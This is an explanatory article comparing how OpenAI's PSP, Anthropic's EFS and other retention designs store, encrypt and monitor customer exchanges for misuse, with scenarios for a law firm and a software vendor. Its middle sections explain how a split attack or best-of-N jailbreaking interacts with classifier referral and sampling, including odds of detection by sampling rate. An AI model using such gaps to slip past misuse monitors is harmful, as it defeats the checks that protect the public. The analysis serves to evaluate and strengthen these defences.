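Who can decrypt the record depends on the bank's settings. According to Convective, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record if the bank uses its own encryption key. This implies that OpenAI's key may be enough if the bank doesn't use its own. In OpenAI's general system for customer keys, OpenAI never holds the customer's master key but needs permission to encrypt and decrypt with it. PSP probably works similarly, so OpenAI's software could read the text for as long as the bank allowed it.

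It is less clear whether the bank can open the record without OpenAI. OpenAI says customers can investigate alerts using information in their own systems, which may mean logs they keep separately. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that PSP does not give a business a forensic record, and that OpenAI does not claim it does. Under EFS, the bank's security team can read the flagged exchanges in its own storage.

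OpenAI makes one exception to its rule that staff never see content. If its software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, even under zero data retention (ZDR).

### Where OpenAI's system stands in December 2026

OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on September 22, according to Convective. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed PSP as a setting for ZDR customers and referred to a published white paper. PSP is therefore past the preview stage, though customers still need OpenAI's approval and must meet technical requirements. The documentation also still lists ordinary ZDR, without PSP, so OpenAI may not require every ZDR customer to keep a record.

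The Stack correctly reported in September that OpenAI's customers could also store the data on their own infrastructure. OpenAI now requires customers who combine ZDR with PSP to set up storage they control.

OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after written notice. It can then apply "Private Retention", under which OpenAI holds encrypted logs and nobody reviews them unless the law requires it. When OpenAI presented PSP in August as a way to continue offering ZDR, it did not mention this right. A bank comparing the two companies should ask OpenAI when it would use the right, and ask Anthropic about the two-year exception for flagged content.

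### A full record or a selection

Anthropic describes EFS as sending all of a customer's exchanges with Covered Models to the customer's own storage. PSP stores only the exchanges that a classifier refers or the sampling policy selects, so the customer has much less sensitive material to protect. PSP should still work well against best-of-N jailbreaking, because a classifier would flag most of the variations and PSP would store them.

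PSP may do worse against an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. If no single request looks suspicious enough to refer, only sampling can preserve the pieces. In the earlier invented example, 1 account in 10,000 was misusing the model, and the suspect account sent twenty requests that were each 1.5 times likelier under misuse. Suppose the classifier refers none of them and the system stores a random share:

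| Share of requests stored | Average number stored | Odds of misuse multiplied by | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.015% |
| 20% | 4 | about 5 | 0.05% |
| 50% | 10 | about 58 | 0.6% |
| 100% | 20 | about 3,300 | 25% |

A system that stored one request in five would have almost no reason to suspect this account.

The real gap could be much smaller. OpenAI could set the classifier to refer exchanges that are only slightly odd, and could sample an account more heavily once anything about it looked unusual. Convective does not give the sampling rate or the classifier's threshold. Both matter more to PSP's chances against a patient attacker than anything in OpenAI's August description.

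### Who acts on misuse

When the provider holds the logs, the public relies on it to deal with misuse. Its reviewers can read a flagged conversation, compare it with activity at other companies and close the account, whatever the customer wants. This is the main advantage of the June rule, and it matters most when the customer is the one misusing the model. But the customer has to trust the provider's staff and security. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

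If the provider stores nothing, the customer has to trust it to delete the text, and the public has to rely on the classifiers to detect misuse the first time. The provider can still act on what the classifiers flag, but if they miss an attack and a victim later complains, the provider has no text to review.

EFS leaves the review to the customer, so the public depends on the customer to respond honestly. Anthropic apparently receives a signal about each possible threat, but it has not explained what it does with these signals.

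OpenAI says more explicitly that it can use the category and severity of an alert to decide whether to act against a customer. For severe risks, it can also impose "Safety Retention" on a specific customer, which lets its staff read exchanges that its classifiers have flagged. Anthropic has published no equivalent for EFS. OpenAI's promise to notify the customer in advance weakens Safety Retention, because a guilty customer would have time to stop or switch to another company's model.

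Enforcement based on a label can also hurt honest customers. Suppose OpenAI receives a "severe" cyber alert about a security firm that is testing a client's network with permission. The firm can appeal by sharing the exchanges, but these may describe weaknesses the client has not yet fixed. The firm might have to choose between breaking its promise of confidentiality to the client and losing access to the model.

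### What a breach would expose

Every design leaves requests readable on the provider's computers while the model works on them, so an intruder there could see live traffic. The designs differ in how much past traffic an intruder could reach.

| Design | Break-in at the provider | Break-in at the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-held logs | About 30 days of exchanges from many customers | Whatever the customer chose to log |
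| Checks with nothing stored | Classifier results | Whatever the customer chose to log |
| EFS | Alerts the provider has kept, and possibly customers' records through the monitor | At least 30 days of exchanges, if the thief can also use the key |
| PSP | The index and alert labels, and possibly customers' records through the monitor | Up to 30 days of selected exchanges, if the thief can decrypt them |

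EFS and PSP remove the single large archive that makes provider-held logs attractive to thieves, but the monitor is still a central target because it needs permission to read many customers' storage. An intruder who took control of it might be able to open those customers' records one customer at a time. Customers that log access to their storage could notice the intrusion and shut the monitor out. On Amazon Bedrock, the intruder would have to break into AWS's monitor instead of Anthropic's.

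Moving the archive also makes security less uniform. A large bank may protect its records as well as Anthropic or OpenAI could, but a small company that has never run a sensitive archive may protect its records less well. Its data would then be less safe under EFS than under the June rule.

### What an outsider could check

An EFS customer, and presumably a PSP customer, can see that the record exists in its own storage and which identities have opened it. If the provider holds the logs or promises to store nothing, the customer mostly has to trust the provider, because it cannot search the provider's computers for a forgotten copy.

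The customer's clients and the public can check very little in any of the four designs. As of early September, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its new system or its specific criteria for calling something unsafe, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Gogia said in August that security companies have long built detection on derived signals, so the hard part of a system like PSP is verifying it.

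Hardware can provide some of that verification. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the chip isolates from whoever runs the machine. In remote attestation, the chip signs a statement identifying the software inside, so an outsider can check whether it matches the software the company promised to run. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes a system of this kind built on AMD and NVIDIA hardware. Anthropic has researched a way to decrypt customers' requests only in hardware-protected systems, but it has not said that the EFS monitor runs in such a system.

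Attestation could show a law firm that only an approved program had read its files and that the program could send out nothing except alerts, but not that the program was good at finding misuse or that anyone acted on what it found. It also makes it harder for a provider to update its monitor as soon as attackers find a new trick, because each update gives outsiders different software to inspect. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved difficulties.

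### A law firm with privileged documents

Suppose a firm of forty lawyers wants to use an AI model to sort a client's private documents for a lawsuit.

Provider-held logs are the worst choice for this firm, because an outside company would have the documents and its reviewers might read them. A court could also stop the provider from deleting the documents. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a judge ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had erased, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI said customers with ZDR were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

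Storing nothing suits the firm best, because the client's documents are already in the firm's own filing system and using the model doesn't create another archive. With Claude, though, the firm can have this arrangement permanently only on older models.

EFS keeps outside reviewers away and lets the firm decide which lawyer may read a flagged exchange. But the firm must protect a second copy of the documents, and the other side in a lawsuit might request the logs. Privilege should still cover much of their contents, but someone would have to sort the protected material from the rest. It is also unsettled whether a court could obtain logs held in customers' storage through a lawsuit against the AI company. A forty-lawyer firm may also have no security team to read the alerts.

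PSP would leave a smaller archive, but if the firm defends people accused of hacking or making drugs, that archive might contain its most sensitive case files, because a classifier is most likely to refer those. OpenAI would also learn from an alert what kind of activity its systems suspected. If OpenAI then restricted the account, the firm might need its client's consent before sharing the exchanges in an appeal.

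EFS looks better than PSP for this firm if the firm can find someone to handle the alerts, because it wouldn't have to justify privileged work to an outsider. That could change if Anthropic uses EFS signals to enforce its rules in the same way.

### A software company with customers of its own

Suppose a software company sells a contract-review tool to 200 banks and law firms. The tool runs on Claude, and all their documents pass through the software company's account.

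This company can't assume it qualifies for EFS. In September, Anthropic said it was "working to support third-party offerings" that serve customers eligible for EFS. Anthropic also lets "certain products built on Claude" pass transitional ZDR on to their own eligible business customers. It says it is working to support more products but doesn't name any. Eligibility seems to depend on both the end customer and the product, so the company might have to offer Fable 5.2 under ZDR to some of its 200 customers and an older model to the rest.

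Several companies in this position supported EFS when Anthropic announced it. Snowflake, which stores and analyzes data for other businesses, said that data would stay "in the customer's environment, under keys they control". For the contract-review company, it matters a lot whether that environment is its own or its clients'.

If the record is kept in the software company's storage, setup is simple and the monitor can compare activity across all 200 customers. But one break-in could then expose contracts from every customer. The banks and law firms would avoid giving Anthropic an archive, but they would create one at a smaller company with fewer security staff.

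If each bank and law firm stores its own part of the data, a break-in at one firm exposes only that firm's data. The software company then needs 200 sets of permissions, and one customer could interrupt the monitoring by changing a setting. The monitor may also miss an intruder who uses stolen logins at several firms.

In either case, the software company should attach a stable identifier to each end customer's requests. Without one, the monitor might combine harmless questions from a bank and a law firm and raise a false alert. The identifier would also show which customer an alert concerned, so the software company could pass the alert on without its staff reading privileged text.

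The other designs would also cause problems for this company. With provider-held logs, it would have to tell all 200 customers that Anthropic was holding their documents. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. If one dishonest user triggered enforcement against the whole account, all 200 customers could lose the tool. Checks with nothing stored would be easiest to sell, but the company would struggle to find out afterward which user had misused the tool.

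### The missing measurement

Based on what the companies have published, EFS probably gives a monitor better records for finding a split attack, while PSP deals more convincingly with a dishonest customer because OpenAI says how it can intervene. Provider-held logs work well in both cases, but they require more trust in the provider than many regulated companies can give. Storing nothing protects privacy best and becomes more attractive as real-time classifiers improve.

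The comparison would change most if someone ran the same planted attacks through all four designs and published how many each caught. If PSP's selected exchanges revealed nearly as many attacks as a full record, Anthropic would find it hard to justify making customers keep everything. If they revealed far fewer, OpenAI's customers would have a smaller archive, but people would be harmed by attacks that a full record would have revealed. If linking requests didn't reveal many more attacks in any of the designs, companies would have a good argument for going back to keeping no record.
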